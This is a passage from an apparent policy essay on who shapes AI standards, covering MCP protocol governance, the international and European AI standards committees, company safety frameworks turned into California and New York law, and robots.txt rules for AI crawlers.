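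If a large company such as OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that MCP lacked, many developers would support it to reach ChatGPT's users, which would give the maintainers a reason to adopt it. MCP Apps came about partly this way, since it built on a kit that OpenAI had already released for making apps. A large company's threat to leave is probably a stronger check on the lead maintainers than anything in the written rules, but a small developer or a group of users can't make that threat.

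People can also leave MCP without creating a competitor. Many coding agents already use tools by typing commands, as a programmer would, and some developers argue that this makes MCP less relevant. The maintainers replied in April that businesses need a place to control what agents may do. Cooper accepted that there won't be one protocol for everything. MCP is easier to abandon than TCP/IP because an agent can read a service's documentation and call it directly, whereas a computer can't reach the internet without IP.

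### How far the comparison with the internet holds

The companies that fund agent protocols eventually need a return, unlike the internet's public funders. They have reason to keep MCP open while openness brings them customers, but they could restrict it later, as large chat services did with XMPP. Private funding therefore makes an early norm such as openness less likely to last.

Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk estimated that MCP took 13 weeks to become widely known, compared with about 13 months for Docker, a tool for packaging software. Adoption this fast makes early choices more durable, though perhaps less than the number of MCP servers suggests, because the servers are small programs that their owners can replace fairly easily.

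Easy software updates make early technical choices less durable. A few companies run the most popular assistants and can update them for everyone within days. If those companies agreed to stop supporting an unsafe method, server owners would have to change or lose most of their users. Browser makers used similar power to spread HTTPS. Bucknall and colleagues argue that agent protocols could face security problems at least as serious as the internet's. That seems too pessimistic about weaknesses in the protocol itself, although they are right that some of the problem lies in the models. People fall for much the same scams from one decade to the next, but each new model may have different weaknesses, so a safeguard that works this year could be useless the next.

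Most of the internet's designers weren't selling products that depended on their protocols, whereas MCP's lead and core maintainers work for companies that sell agents or the services agents use. Those companies gain from keeping the final say, which makes MCP's governance more durable than its technical design. Competition among them gives each a reason to stop the others from changing the protocol to favour themselves, but not to share authority with anyone else. In the IETF's revolt of 1992, by contrast, most participants didn't work for the people they were overruling. The platinum cap will be a good test of the companies' willingness to share authority once the veto expires, because the eight will then be free to admit a ninth but will lose some influence if they do.

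## Who sets AI standards in official bodies, companies and law

The companies behind MCP control it because they wrote it and employ its maintainers. In the official bodies that write AI standards, countries have the votes, although companies employ many of the drafters.

### How a draft becomes an official standard

The main international committee is SC 42, which ISO (the body behind OSI) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, created in 2017. Each country has one member, usually its national standards body. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that even a government's own AI safety institute would have to work through that member. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries are the only voters, eight of them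 can block it.

In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating countries and 16 observers in SC 42. The committee's first chair, Wael Diab, is due to stay in the post until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

Europe's committee, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Its standards can have legal force under the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. There are normally five steps:

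1. The European Commission requests a standard. For the AI Act it named ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. Experts who have joined through their national bodies write a draft.
3. The national bodies invite public comments and vote.
4. They vote again on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

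After that, authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but then they have to show that they comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says its officials attend JTC 21's meetings but don't write the standards.

### Who takes part in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people described as taking part.

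| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The Observatory concluded that industry dominates, since companies and consultancies make up 55% of the experts. But in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

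The two results may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample counted as independents, up to 62% of the sample would come from outside companies. But consultants don't have to disclose their clients, so a headcount can't show how independent they are. The Observatory's method may also miss people who don't advertise their work online.

Headcounts are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people kept up with its work and at most five wrote the standards. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, and later realising that they all had the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present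 their national committee's agreed position, but they could help shape it beforehand.

The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. They can't vote. The workers' representative, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), receives about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards. But the organisations have some influence. The small-business one leads the working group on risk and quality management, two of the most important subjects.

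JTC 21 keeps its agendas, minutes and working documents closed to the public, while anyone can read the IETF's drafts and mailing lists. The Observatory complained, and the Ombudsman's inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had asked the Commission for more openness. The Commission had argued that releasing working documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

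### The fight over an earlier standard

European standards bodies prefer to use international standards where they can, and the Observatory found that more than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled ISO/IEC texts.

One of those texts was ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and then became JTC 21's editor on the same subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's standard for quality management.

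The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, mainly because it covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. For example, if a hiring program wrongly rejects older applicants and few of them find out, the employer's risk of being sued may be small even though the harm to the applicants is large.

JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line and keep what fitted. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. CEN and CENELEC adopted the resulting standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The early drafters lost on the central definition, but the discussion still started from their text.

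### Late standards and new work on agents

EN 18286 was the first standard to support the AI Act (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It covers only one of the ten areas, and Euronews (2025) reported that standards for all ten had been due by August 2025.

To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if it passed the vote after public comments. They also asked for small drafting groups of "already active experts", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This was practical, but it favoured people who had joined early. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI quality consortium, describes heated debates among the experts over working methods and participation rules.

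Official work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage trusted use of agents and strengthen US dominance in the technology. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the initiative has so far produced a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may access, and a request for comments on their security. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have also begun writing agent standards. Many developers will already have built their products around MCP by the time these bodies finish.

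### From company policy to state law

Companies had a bigger head start with safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will handle the most serious dangers from its models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both broadly require the company to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further.

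Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish frameworks of this kind, under commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. A California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish them since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027.

| | Company frameworks, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California and New York |
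|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| If safeguards aren't good enough | A promise to stop | A promise to stop, in extreme cases | No duty to stop |
| Publication | The company's choice | Promised | Required |
| Reporting serious incidents to the state | Not required | Not required | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | None in law | None in law | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

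Legislators kept the basic approach the companies had taken, including the companies' right to choose the thresholds. They added penalties and gave the companies duties to the public. California also defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

The promise to stop is the main part that didn't become state law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it. The companies' early texts therefore can't fully explain the content of the laws, because legislators also lost a political fight in which much of the industry lobbied against stricter rules.

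Companies have also weakened their own promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. California's law may add to the pressure to promise less, because it can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. The law can't explain OpenAI's change, which came months before it passed.

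The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models kept more of the original idea. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, although they still write the criteria for that judgment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It traces these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

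### A convention for web crawlers

The rules for web crawlers, programs that automatically collect pages, began with a 1994 proposal by Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor. He suggested that website owners put a file called robots.txt on their sites, listing the parts that crawlers should avoid. Koster stated that nobody would enforce it.

Search engines generally obeyed anyway. They needed website owners' goodwill, and owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent. The convention worked for 28 years before the IETF published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022. Koster wrote the RFC with three Google employees. They settled details, such as that a crawler should stay away from the whole site if a server error stops it from reading the file. They kept the file, its location and the lack of enforcement, and warned that the rules were not "a form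 of access authorization".

ChatGPT came out two months later. Companies that collect pages to train AI models may send few visitors back, so site owners have less reason to let their crawlers in. But robots.txt makes it hard to block only those crawlers, because owners can use it to specify which pages a named crawler may visit but not how the pages may be used. An owner who wants their pages in search results but not in training data has to list each AI crawler by name, and new ones keep appearing.

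Many website owners have tried to keep AI crawlers out with robots.txt, a file that crawlers can ignore. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues studied C4, a large collection of web text used for training. They found that within about a year, new robots.txt restrictions had barred AI crawlers from at least 5% of its text, and from at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources.

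In early 2025 the IETF formed a working group called AIPREF to fix part of this problem. Its drafts define a vocabulary for stating how others may use a page, such as allowing search but not AI training. Owners could put these preferences in robots.txt or send them with each page. The group missed its original target of August 2025, partly because members disagreed about whether a search engine's own summary of results counts as search or AI. Enforcement is outside the group's scope, so compliance would still be voluntary, which is the part of Koster's design that AI companies can most easily exploit.

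European law has given Koster's robots.txt format new force and entrenched it further. Since 2019, EU copyright law has let rights holders opt out of commercial data mining in a machine-readable way. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to obey robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it.

### Can the law reset an early norm?

The user of a protocol has to wait for other people to switch, but a legislature can order everyone to change on the same day. An early draft might therefore seem to matter only until legislators step in. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 supports this view, as do the incident reports that California and New York now require, which were not among the commitments in the 2023 frameworks.

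But "at any time" is too strong, because governments often depend on the people whose work they want to change. The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but Smith reports that delays to the standards put that timetable in doubt. The slow drafting helped to delay the law. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

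The Commission could write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. It also rejected strict conflict-of-interest rules for JTC 21 because they would exclude AI companies, whose expertise is needed. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules for using common specifications and a role for other standards organisations (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal would make the threat of bypassing JTC 21 more believable.

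Early drafters' choices seem easiest to overturn when the law states a specific goal and lets someone reject drafts that don't meet it. The AI Act did both for quality management, but California's law does neither for safety thresholds, and no official can reject a company's framework for setting them too high. Legislators may also have kept the companies' approach because they thought it sensible, and a later draft by someone else might have looked much the same. A state that set its own thresholds would be a useful comparison.
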